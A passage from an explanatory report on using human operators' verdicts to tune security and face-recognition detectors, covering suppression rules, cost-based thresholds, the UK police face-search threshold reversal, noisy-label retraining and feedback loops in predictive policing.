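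The simplest defence is to limit how much any one source can contribute. Suppose 2,000 honest users each report a message as spam, and a spammer reports it as legitimate 100 times from each of 50 accounts. If every report counts, only 29% call the message spam, but if each account counts once, 98% do.

A spammer who can create 5,000 accounts will defeat this limit, so services also have to group accounts that probably belong to the same person, such as those opened on the same day from the same network. They can also give more weight to accounts whose earlier reports turned out to be right. Both measures can give too little weight to honest users, because new users have no history and an office whose employees share a network may look like a single spammer. A strict limit also reduces the influence of an honest expert who reports more bad messages than anyone else.

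In a security operations centre, verdicts come from a few employees, and limiting each one's influence means something different. If ten analysts share the running example's queue equally and one of them dismisses everything, total confirmations fall from about 56 a day to 50, which is within normal day-to-day variation. Seeded cases would expose the analyst much sooner. With 20 seeded threats a day, this analyst would receive about two a day and miss all ten in a working week. An honest analyst with an 80% success rate would do that about once in ten million weeks.

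A more careful insider would judge the tests properly and dismiss only an accomplice's alerts. Assigning alerts at random makes this difficult, because nine out of ten of the accomplice's alerts would go to somebody else. The software should also prevent analysts from picking alerts out of the shared queue or reassigning them without leaving a record.

Attackers outside the organisation may be able to exploit honest verdicts. They can repeatedly trigger the same alert with harmless activity, which analysts correctly dismiss each time, and then use the same method for a real attack. Limits on each source of events help prevent this, but limits on each analyst don't, because every verdict is honest. If 500 dismissals all concern one outside address, an engineer should treat them as one piece of evidence about that address, not as 500 reasons to trust everything that looks like it.

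## Changing thresholds and suppression rules

The quickest ways to act on operators' verdicts don't change the detection model. A team can move the threshold, add an *exception* that stops a detection rule from firing in specified circumstances, or write a *suppression rule* that closes or hides a class of alerts without human review. These changes can take effect within minutes, whereas retraining a model requires new data and further testing.

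| Change | Who usually makes it | What it covers | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the threshold | Engineers or managers who run the detector | Every kind of event | Verdicts on events that score between the old and new thresholds |
| Exception | Whoever maintains the rule, in some teams the analyst who dismissed the alert | One detection rule | The alert itself, leaving only the raw log, if anyone keeps it |
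| Suppression rule | Often an analyst who works on the queue | One pattern of alerts | The verdict, though the software can keep the hidden alert |

An analyst who is tired of alerts about a server that copies large files every night can add an exception, which makes the data-theft rule ignore that server, or a suppression rule, which closes the alerts after they are created. The suppression rule is usually safer, because an investigator who later learns of a break-in can search the closed alerts.

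Mistakes in any of these changes are hard to notice because operators can't confirm an alert they never see. If the team in the running example raised its threshold and lost 600 harmless alerts and ten real threats, its queue would contain 35 threats in 435 alerts. Precision would rise from 4.3% to 8.0%, but recall would fall from 90% to 70%, and the team couldn't detect that fall from its operators' verdicts.

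Lowering a threshold has the opposite effect, because the resulting mistakes appear in the queue the next morning as false alarms. A team that responds only to errors it can see will therefore tend to raise thresholds and add exceptions, as the maintainers of public detection rules did in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Every threshold implies a view of how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one threat, whether or not anyone has stated it. Let p be the probability that an event is a threat, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed threat. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the alert is wasted only if the event is harmless. Raising none has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

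p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Chowdhury and Tanvir used this balance for analysts' escalation decisions. If a missed threat does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. At that threshold, raising alerts would still be justified even if 499 out of 500 were false.

In the running example, four of the 2,000 events just below the threshold are threats, a rate of 0.2%. Lowering the threshold to include these events would flag the four threats but add 1,996 false alarms. Each flagged threat is worth 500 false alarms, so the benefit and the harm would be almost equal.

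But the formula assumes that an alert always stops the threat, and operators in the example confirm only 80% of the threats they see. If s is the share that they confirm, the condition becomes:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + s × C_miss)

If operators stop 80% of flagged threats (s = 80%), the threshold rises to 0.25%. Flagging the 2,000 events would then stop an average of 3.2 threats a day, which is worth 1,600 false alarms, but it would cause 1,996. It would also nearly triple the queue, leaving operators about a third of the time for each alert, so they would probably miss more threats.

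The rule also needs *calibrated* probabilities, which many detectors don't produce. If a detector is calibrated, about one in 500 of the events it gives a probability of 0.2% will be a threat. If engineers trained a model on data in which threats were ten times as common as in real traffic, and did not correct for the difference, its probabilities for rare threats would be about ten times too high. A threshold set at 0.2% would in effect be about 0.02%, and false alarms would fill the queue.

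A random audit can show whether the probabilities below the threshold are right, which verdicts on alerts can't do. The earlier audit of the 2,000 events just under the threshold found about 30 threats in a month. Even if the auditors missed none, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13% to 0.29%. That range includes both 0.2% and 0.25%, so a month of careful auditing wouldn't be enough to decide whether to lower the threshold.

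Even with perfect probabilities, setting a threshold requires deciding whose burdens to count. If an analyst closes a false alarm after five minutes, that time may be most of the burden. If the alert sends a guard to search someone's bag, the search also burdens that person, but the security team's budget doesn't include this. Suppose the burden on the person searched is four times the burden on the team. Counting both makes the total burden of a false alarm five times as large, which reduces the ratio from 500 to 100 and raises the threshold to about 1%.

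British guidance on live face recognition leaves the choice of threshold largely to the police. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, advised forces to maximise true alerts while keeping false ones to "an acceptable level", according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. It did not specify to whom the level must be acceptable. The article also reported that no law told forces what threshold to use. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pointed out in late 2024 that police could lower thresholds without judicial oversight, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Since July 2024, London's Metropolitan Police has used a threshold of 0.64, which the National Physical Laboratory recommends.

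### When 200 dismissals are not enough

Suppose analysts have dismissed all 200 alerts that fit one pattern, such as large night-time transfers from a backup server. By the rule of three, 200 harmless alerts in a row are consistent with a threat rate of up to 3 ÷ 200, or about 1.5%. That is more than seven times the break-even rate of 0.2%, so the dismissals alone don't show that the pattern is safe to suppress.

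The 1.5% limit also holds only if every verdict was right. If operators confirm only a share s of real threats, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (200 × s). With s at 80%, it is 1.9%. If operators are so used to the pattern that they close half of these alerts unread, s falls to 40% and the limit rises to nearly 4%.

A record with no confirmations is a little suspicious. Operators in the running example wrongly confirm 2% of harmless alerts, so 200 harmless alerts should produce about four confirmations. The chance of getting none is less than 2%. Either this pattern is unusually easy to recognise, or operators have stopped reading the alerts.

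The 1.5% is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero. Knowing why the alerts are harmless can also be better evidence than any number of dismissals. If the analyst has traced the transfers to a scheduled backup, the suppression rule should cover only the backup's server, destination and hours, because a rule that covered every large transfer at night would also hide a data thief's transfers.

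The rule also needs an expiry date and a review sample. Suppose the pattern raises 20 alerts a day and the rule expires after 90 days. For the first 30 days, the software sends a random half of the alerts to operators and hides the rest. For the remaining 60 days, it sends a random tenth. Over the 90 days, operators review 420 alerts instead of 1,800.

If they correctly dismiss all 420, the total rises to 620 dismissals and the limit falls to about 0.5%, which is still above the break-even rate. Reviewing and correctly dismissing all 1,800 would have lowered it to 0.15%. The rule saves 1,380 reviews but leaves the team with less evidence, so they will have to rely partly on what the analyst knows about the backup when they decide whether to renew it.

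Starting with a large sample limits the damage if the rule is wrong. At a threat rate of 1.5%, operators who recognise 80% of threats would find one after about eight days on average, and by then the rule would have hidden about one other. If the sample were one tenth from the start, they would need about six weeks, and the rule would have hidden 11 others.

After 90 days, the alerts should return unless a named person renews the rule. Without an expiry date, someone has to remember the rule and choose to remove it. The maintainers in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study removed exclusions far less often than they added them. The rule should also end at once if a confirmed threat appears in the sample or if the number of hidden alerts jumps from 20 a day to 200. Software can detect such a jump without taking up analysts' time.

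### The police threshold that went up and came down

Analysts notice false alarms because they have to read them. Detectives who search for a suspect's face are more likely to notice when the search returns nothing. In 2024, this difference helped reverse an attempt to reduce bias in searches of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs.

Two settings determine what a search returns: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, which specifies how closely a face must match. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the Cognitec search algorithm in winter 2023. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the results in September 2024. The algorithm was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40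 or under.

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

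Accounts of the dates appear to conflict but can be reconciled. Wilding and Boffey place the reversal in "the following month", which could mean October 2024. Biometric Update reports the inspectorate as saying that the NPCC told chief constables about the change in November and lowered the setting later that month. Both accounts fit if the chiefs learned of the bias in September and the NPCC ordered the increase in October, then reversed it in November. Neither account dates the order, so October is an inference. On this reading, the higher threshold lasted weeks rather than months.

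### What the laboratory measured

The full results did not become public until December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose custody-style photograph was in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in it, so any match in the second set was false.

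| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person in the database: search found them** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| **Person not in the database: search returned a false match** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
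| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is for a threshold of 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but the lower threshold is much worse for Black women, because 72% of searches for them returned a false match, compared with 10% at 0.80. Raising the threshold increases the ratio but reduces the number of people falsely matched, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise, because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women was so close to zero that one or two more false matches would have changed it considerably.

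At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the remaining differences in false matches not statistically significant, and the search still found 97.4% of the people in the database. That looks like a good compromise on these images. At 0.90, false matches disappeared, but the search missed some groups more often than others, finding 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

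The police have not disclosed the threshold they use, and the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a success rate of over 99% at that threshold. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

Real searches could also produce worse results than the test. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas police often have only a frame from a CCTV camera. The national database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so it contains many more strangers who might resemble a suspect. Its demographic mix is also different, because the laboratory deliberately included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, which makes groups easier to compare.

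The laboratory estimated how the algorithm would perform if suspects had the same demographic profile as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, they made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, compared with 4% when there was no threshold. White men account for 69% of arrests but made up 29% of these false matches. The balanced test database contributes to these gaps, so the figures are not estimates for the national database.

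### The case for lowering it again

The police lost many possible matches. At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means that about 10,500 fewer searches return any candidates for an operator to examine. Some of the missing candidates were presumably offenders whom detectives had no other way to identify. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, also says that these searches have reduced the need to circulate suspects' pictures through media appeals, which benefits suspects who turn out to be innocent.

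A false match also does not lead directly to an arrest, because an operator and an investigating officer both have to check it first. The Home Office treats the results as intelligence, not as proof of identity. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these safeguards. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the NPCC's documents.

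This argument depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Passport staff in White and colleagues' experiment got more than half of their candidate lists wrong, and inspectors found that investigators sometimes failed to corroborate matches. A lower threshold also gives operators more lookalikes to reject. Even excellent reviewers could not remove the bias entirely, because they would still examine innocent people from some groups more often than others.

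### The people who supplied no feedback

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and noted that wrong matches waste police time and harm the people identified. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, found it deeply troubling that police kept using a system they knew was biased.

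The critics' strongest argument is that the people harmed by false matches could rarely complain. The National Physical Laboratory explains that a false match affects someone in the database rather than the unknown person in the suspect's picture, and that this person in the database may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Such people usually have no way of knowing that a search returned their photograph, whereas a detective who gets no match knows immediately and can tell a superior. The feedback that reached the NPCC therefore came from people who benefited from the lower threshold, and a false match may require little more than a second look from them.

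Outsiders who might have spoken for the people in the database did not know about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of it only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The elected officials and deputies who oversee forces said in a statement from the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". They have a point, because forces kept so few records of what happened after searches that the absence of reports is not reassuring.

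### Data that could have settled more of the argument

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show whether the police lost mostly correct matches or false ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only eight percentage points. The much larger fall in real searches could mean that most of the lost matches were false, which would support keeping the higher threshold. It could also mean that grainy CCTV pictures score low even for the right person, so the higher threshold removed many correct matches, which would support lowering it.

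The police could have investigated the effect of a higher threshold before adopting it. Raising the threshold only removes matches that the system already returns, so operators had examined, or could have examined, every match that would be lost. Out of every 1,000 searches, 560 returned a possible match at the old setting and 140 at the new one. Researchers could have taken a random sample of 200 from the 420 searches that no longer returned a match and checked whether each had led to the right person.

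If 100 of the 200 leads removed by the higher threshold had been good, the forces' complaint would have been hard to dismiss. If only four had been good, the threshold would have removed 49 false leads for every good one. By the cost formula, restoring all 200 would then make sense only if losing a good lead was at least 49 times as bad as pursuing a false one.

The researchers would need to break the result down by group, because an acceptable average could hide a very poor rate in searches for Black women. If suspects had the same demographics as the people police arrest, a random sample of 200 would include about two Black women, so the researchers would have to oversample them and weight the results. They would also need later evidence, such as fingerprints or phone records, to check operators' verdicts, because operators can confirm a lookalike.

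The police would also have to record how far each false lead went. A false lead does little harm if an operator rejects the face in ten seconds, but it may do a great deal if an officer questions the person at work. The government already publishes some of this for live cameras. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists the threshold for each deployment at the port of Holyhead, along with correct and incorrect alerts, the interventions that followed and any arrests. If the police kept a similar record for database searches, they would know roughly how many solved burglaries they were weighing against how many innocent people questioned. They would still have to judge how many solved burglaries justify questioning one innocent person.

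A better algorithm would make the choice easier. The police were using an old version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since improved. Between a 2018 update and a 2024 version, the software's false-match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has instead chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

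The new algorithm will need its own threshold, because similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable. Biometric Update reports that the inspectorate wants the national system that will use the algorithm to be in place by December 2027, and wants the NPCC to specify by the end of that year what forces must record about their searches. If the system and the recording requirements are both finished only at their deadlines, the police will have to choose the first threshold before those records exist.

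## Retraining a detector on operators' verdicts

Changing a detector's alert threshold changes how many events it flags, but not how it ranks them. If the detector scores nightly backups higher than file thefts, every threshold that catches the thefts will also flag the backups. To change the ranking, engineers have to retrain the model. They give a learning program past events, each labelled "threat" or "harmless", and the program adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. Many of those labels come from operators' verdicts, so the model can learn to repeat the operators' mistakes.

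### Turning verdicts into labels

Engineers first have to decide whether the model should predict if an event is a threat or if an analyst would investigate it. An analyst's verdict is reliable evidence of whether the event is a threat only if the analyst was right.

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) sorted several thousand investigations from companies' security operations centers into actionable alerts and four kinds of non-actionable alerts. The table shows one way to convert those verdicts into labels for a model that predicts threats.

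| Verdict | Training label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Threat, once an investigation confirms it | Analysts escalate some alerts that prove harmless |
| Benign positive | Harmless, if the data show why the activity was expected | A security test can look identical to an attack |
| False positive from a flawed rule | Harmless | The event's details are correct |
| False positive from faulty data | None | The model would learn from incorrect details |
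| Undetermined | None until someone resolves the case | The analyst had too little evidence |

Wei and colleagues count undetermined cases as non-actionable, so an engineer who used only their two main headings would label all of these cases harmless. Setting them aside is safer, but it can leave out the most dangerous cases. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) tested DeepCASE, the alert-grouping system, on a public data set. On average, it left 8,558 of 127,152 alerts unscored, and three quarters of those belonged to attacks. DeepCASE caught 93% of the attack alerts it scored, but only 67% of all attack alerts.

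Software could not resolve those cases, and analysts may struggle with different ones. Still, a team should keep its unresolved cases in a separate file, label them once the outcomes are known, and report how many remain.

### Splitting the data by time and weighting it

Engineers should train the model on older cases and test it on newer ones. If they split the cases at random, they may train the model on Wednesday's alerts from an attack and test it on Tuesday's alerts from the same attack. Ndichu and colleagues cite work by Pendlebury and others showing that ignoring the order of events inflates reported performance.

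Labels need dates too, because verdicts can be corrected later. In the earlier example of a login from Spain, the analyst dismissed the alert at once, and an investigator discovered the stolen password on day 12. A model trained today should use the corrected label. But to find out how a model trained on day 10 would have performed, engineers must train it on the dismissal, because the theft had not yet been discovered. Turcotte and colleagues applied this rule to public data that had no verdict times. They assumed that analysts took between one and 16 minutes to reach a verdict, based on triage times at Sophos, a company whose analysts monitor other organisations' networks.

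The training data also need the inverse-probability weights that an audit uses. Suppose the team in the running example trains on one day's alerts and the two audits described earlier. Each of the 1,045 alerts counts as one event, each of the 500 reviews just below the threshold as four, and each of the 100 random reviews of lower-scoring events as about 970. Without weights, alerts would make up 64% of the training data, although they are only 1% of events.

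Large weights magnify mistakes. If an auditor wrongly confirmed one of those 100 random events, it would count as 970 threats in the training data, when the true daily total is 50. Engineers can cap the weights, which makes the model more stable but less representative.

Sophos's triage system, AACT, closes alerts that analysts would probably dismiss. The company removes those alerts from later training data so that the model doesn't learn from its own decisions. In one six-month period, this removed 728,834 of about 1.2 million alerts and raised the share that analysts had investigated from 13% to 34%. A model trained on the remaining alerts without reweighting would tend to overestimate how often an alert deserves investigation. Sophos also sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise close, which could represent the missing alerts if weighted suitably.

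### What wrong labels do

Random mistakes by operators do limited damage to a model's ranking. Suppose operators confirm 80% of threats and 2% of harmless alerts, whatever the alert looks like. Among groups of similar alerts, they will confirm 2% of alerts in a group with no threats, 9.8% in a group with 10% threats, and 41% in a group with 50% threats. The groups are still in the correct order, so a model trained on enough verdicts can learn to rank them. But the differences between groups are smaller, so the model needs more data to detect them, and its probabilities will be wrong.

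Mistakes that depend on the case are much more harmful. Operators in the running example dismiss nine real threats a day. If all nine are thefts disguised as backups, a month of verdicts will contain 270 such thefts, all labelled harmless. More data of this kind will only strengthen the model's tendency to classify disguised thefts as harmless. If the team then tests the model against operators' verdicts, dismissing those thefts will count as correct.

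Turcotte and colleagues know of two incidents that AACT missed completely during six months of live use at Sophos. In each case, AACT closed an alert and no other alert revealed the same attack. The researchers attribute both misses to alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train a model when some labels are wrong and no one knows which. A model is trained to minimise *loss*, a penalty for predictions that don't fit the labels. Their method changes the penalty to allow for the chance that each label is wrong.

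Let a be the share of real threats that operators dismiss, and b the share of harmless alerts that they confirm. For an alert that an operator confirmed:

corrected loss = [(1 − b) × loss if threat − a × loss if harmless] ÷ (1 − a − b)

For an alert that an operator dismissed:

corrected loss = [(1 − a) × loss if harmless − b × loss if threat] ÷ (1 − a − b)

In the running example, a is 20% and b is 2%. Each confirmation therefore counts as about 1.26 threats and minus 0.26 harmless alerts, while each dismissal counts as about 1.03 harmless alerts and minus 0.03 threats. Over 56 confirmations and 989 dismissals, these add up to 45 threats and 1,000 harmless alerts, which are the true numbers.

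The wrong labels are still wrong, but their effects cancel out on average. With enough data, the program should learn roughly what it would have learned from correct labels. The team has to know both error rates, which must add up to less than 100%. It can measure them with seeded cases.

The method also assumes the error rates are the same for every kind of threat and every kind of harmless alert. Automation bias breaks this assumption by making operators' mistakes depend on what the system highlights. Suppose the screen highlights 100 harmless backup alerts a day and operators confirm all of them without checking. They judge the other 945 alerts as usual, confirming 36 of the 45 threats and 18 of the 900 harmless alerts. Overall, b rises to 11.8%, while a stays at 20%.

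If the team measures both rates correctly and applies the formula, the total still comes to 45 threats, but the backup alerts count as 129 threats and all the other alerts as minus 84. The model will learn the system's own mistake, that backups are dangerous, and the correction makes this worse by counting each false confirmation as 1.29 threats.

If operators confirm every alert the screen highlights, their verdicts give no information about which of those alerts are threats. Separate error rates for highlighted alerts would not solve this problem, so the team needs new verdicts on a sample of these alerts with the highlighting hidden.

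Ndichu and colleagues say that formal methods for handling wrong labels are underexplored in research on alert screening. They also warn that tired analysts may produce labels with the same biases that researchers hope to remove.

### Setting the threshold for the new model

Like a new face-search algorithm, a retrained model needs its own threshold. The team could choose one that produces a manageable number of alerts or one that keeps missed threats below a limit. On Sophos's historical data, for example, AACT could close 34% of alerts while wrongly closing 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated, and closing more alerts would have raised that error rate.

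A model trained on uncorrected verdicts estimates how likely an operator is to confirm an event, not how likely the event is to be a threat, so choosing its threshold from costs requires extra care. In the previous section, an alert was worthwhile if the chance of a threat was at least 0.25%. If operators have the same error rates on all events, they would confirm about 2.2% of events with that chance and 2.0% of events that were certainly harmless. An engineer who set the threshold at 0.25% would therefore flag everything. The right setting is 2.2%, but it is so close to 2.0% that a small error in the model or in the measured error rates could double the queue.

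### When the truth arrives late

Some verdicts are available for training within minutes, but customers or investigators may take weeks to discover what happened. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, studied this delay in payment-card fraud, using more than 75 million transactions from three years.

Each day, a detector sends the most suspicious cards to investigators, who check the transactions and quickly report which were fraudulent. Nobody checks most of the other transactions. The bank learns about fraud among them when customers notice it on their statements. It treats the rest as genuine if nobody complains within a set period.

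The investigators' verdicts are recent and include a high share of fraud, but they cover only the few cards that the detector selected. The delayed labels cover nearly everything else, but they are older and overwhelmingly concern genuine payments. If engineers pooled the two sets of labels, the verdicts would have little influence because there are so few of them, even though they are the best evidence about current fraud and about the cases that are hardest to classify.

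Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then combined their estimates:

combined probability = α × verdict model + (1 − α) × delayed model

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the verdict model. With this method, a larger share of the cards sent to investigators proved fraudulent than with a single model trained on the pooled data. This share, the precision of the daily alerts, matters most to a team that can check only a fixed number of cards.

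Security teams can also keep operators' verdicts separate from delayed labels. In the running example, a week of verdicts would contribute 7,315 labels, about 1% of that week's 700,000 events, so they would again have little influence if pooled with the rest. But security teams usually have poorer delayed labels. A company has no equivalent of a customer who reads a monthly card statement, so a month without complaints is much weaker evidence that a login was harmless than that a card payment was genuine.

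### Three ways to learn from analysts

*AI²* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of the whole cycle. The system looked for unusual behaviour in a company's logs and showed analysts the most unusual cases each day. It trained a second model on the analysts' labels and used both methods to choose the next day's cases. The second model could learn which kinds of unusual behaviour were dangerous, which outlier detection alone cannot do.

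AACT relies more directly on analysts' past decisions. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same type over the previous one, seven and 30 days, both for that customer and for all customers. It does the same for the accounts and machines involved. A model trained on past decisions then estimates whether an analyst would investigate the new alert.

Because the recent decisions are inputs to the model, AACT can react to a new verdict within about five minutes, without retraining. But a wrong verdict can affect the next scores just as quickly. According to Turcotte and colleagues, customers usually report wrong labels before the next retraining, but the live scores may already have caused mistakes by then. The researchers propose giving more weight to experienced analysts and to judgments that several analysts share.

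*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, called Learning to Defer with Human Feedback. One model gives each alert a priority, from normal to critical. A second program, the agent, either accepts that priority or sends the alert to an analyst, and it learns from the points it receives. It gains nine points for sending an alert that the analyst changes to critical and one for an alert that the analyst changes to normal. It loses five if the analyst agrees with the original priority, and gets zero if it accepts the priority itself.

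If each alert is considered separately, asking the operator about a potentially critical alert is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong priority exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or 36%. For an alert that would prove normal, the chance must exceed 83%. The points therefore reflect a judgment about how much each kind of mistake matters, as a threshold does.

The three systems' results are not directly comparable, partly because the researchers measured success against different things:

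| System | Tested on | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI² | 3.6 billion lines of real logs | Attacks that people had identified | 3.4 times the detection rate of outlier detection alone, with a fifth of the false positives |
| AACT in live use | 3.1 million alerts over six months | Analysts' verdicts | Closed 61% of alerts, with a false-negative rate of 1.36% |
| AACT on public data | Simulated attacks on test networks | Known attacks | Removed 95% of alerts and missed 9% of attack alerts |
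| Learning to Defer with Human Feedback | Two public data sets of network traffic | The data sets' own labels | 13–16% higher accuracy on critical alerts in one, 60–67% in the other |

AACT's low live error rate means it rarely closed alerts that analysts thought worth investigating. If it closed an alert about an attack that analysts would also have overlooked, the closure would count as correct. The rate comes from the sample of would-be closures sent to analysts, with each type of alert equally represented. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether they reweighted the sample to match the real mix of alerts. If they didn't, the rate could be too high or too low.

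The public data allow AACT to be checked against known attacks, but the analysts were simulated and their verdicts followed the data's labels. A simple rule that used only the recent share of malicious verdicts for each type of alert removed as many alerts as AACT and missed 12% of attack alerts, while AACT missed 9%. Much of AACT's performance therefore came from remembering past verdicts. Turcotte and colleagues caution that these data are less varied than Sophos's.

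In the experiment by Jalalvand and colleagues, the data set's labels served as both the ground truth and the simulated analysts' answers. The analysts were therefore always right, and the test could not show how the system handles human error. On one data set, the agent sent analysts 37% fewer alerts than the methods it was compared with. With real analysts, such a drop might have a bad cause. If they accepted the displayed priority without checking it, the agent would lose five points each time and learn to stop sending them alerts.

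The system also saves each analyst's answer and applies it automatically when an identical alert appears. This saves work and carries no risk if analysts are always right, but a single mistaken "normal" could hide later copies of that alert. The simulation ran for 12 weeks without retraining the model that assigns priorities, so its gains came from learning when to ask analysts, not from a better detector.

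### How few systems face real operations

Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies of alert screening by the setting in which researchers tested them:

| Setting | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real SOC data or live operation | 9 |
| Public benchmarks or simulations of specified attacks | 65 |
| Limited or synthetic data, simplified simulations or no measurements | 13 |

Of the nine papers, six are peer-reviewed tests of a system, two are vendor evaluations or preprints, and one measured a SOC's alerts without trying to change anything. The survey's authors helped write four of the nine. Colleagues who had not co-written those four graded them, but no second person independently checked the grades.

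Ndichu and colleagues counted 26 studies about prioritising alerts, and only two used real operations. AACT would have been a third, but they added it after closing their search and left it out of the count. They put Learning to Defer with Human Feedback in the lowest group because its analysts were simulated, which is fair. They also object to its "AP accuracy" measure, but they apparently take AP to mean average precision, whereas Jalalvand and colleagues use it for alert prioritisation.

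A study can receive a good grade without measuring success against attacks. Live tests expose a system to busy analysts and changing networks, but their labels often come from the same analysts. Public data sets contain known attacks but lack the pressures that cause operators' mistakes. A stronger study would run in more than one organisation and combine live use with seeded attacks and careful review of a random sample. Only one of the 87 studies tested how well its method worked across different environments.

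### Guards as labellers

Guards who already watch the footage can provide the labels that camera companies need. Cloudastructure, which supplies cloud-based video surveillance and remote guards, describes this arrangement in Security Today's *How AI is Closing the Loop Between What Cameras See*. Guards can correct an alert as they handle it, for example by recording that the "person" detected in a garage is a cat with a long shadow. They can also label images during quiet hours, such as 3 a.m.

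The company says that most object detectors learn from clear close-ups that look nothing like surveillance footage. This is plausible, and training on pictures from the cameras in use is a sensible response. The company also says that labels from its guards reduce both false alarms and missed events, but it offers no measurements and has a commercial interest in the claim.

Image labels are easier to check than verdicts on many cybersecurity alerts, because a second person can look at the same image and often settle whether it shows a cat. The guards also review images in which the software found nothing and say whether it missed an object, which could reveal some of the misses that a queue of alerts leaves out. However, the company also suggests using a weaker AI model to select the most interesting 1% of footage for labelling. Guards will never see the objects this model overlooks in the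 other 99% unless the company adds a random sample.

In the labeling tasks, guards see what the software found before they look for mistakes, so their labels are open to automation bias, especially late at night. Hiding the software's answer on some images would show how much it influences their labels.

Even careful labelling will improve the detector mainly on common objects. Guards at an apartment garage will see many cats and people but almost no guns, so their labels can help the software distinguish a cat from an intruder but can do very little to help it recognize a gun. Cloudastructure suggests realistic synthetic images as one way to fill that gap, though people would still have to label them.

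## When repeated retraining reinforces the system's earlier choices

Each retrained detector selects which events people review, and their verdicts train the next version. If one version selects slightly too many events from one place, people will find more threats there, and the next version may select even more from it. Researchers have studied this loop most closely in *predictive policing*, in which software uses records of past crimes to recommend where officers should patrol.

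### How a correct record goes wrong

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime happened in area A or area B. A single officer patrols one area a day. To choose it, the software in effect draws a ball at random, so the officer goes to area A with probability

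n_A ÷ (n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of recorded crimes in the two areas. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds a ball of that area's colour.

Suppose a patrol has a 0.3 chance of discovering a crime in area A and a 0.2 chance in area B, and the record contains 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The record correctly shows that A has 60% of the crime, and A gets 60% of the patrols. But the expected additions on the next day are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 crimes for A and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for B, a ratio of 2.25, although the true ratio is 1.5. A's higher crime rate counts twice, because A gets more patrols and each patrol there finds more crime.

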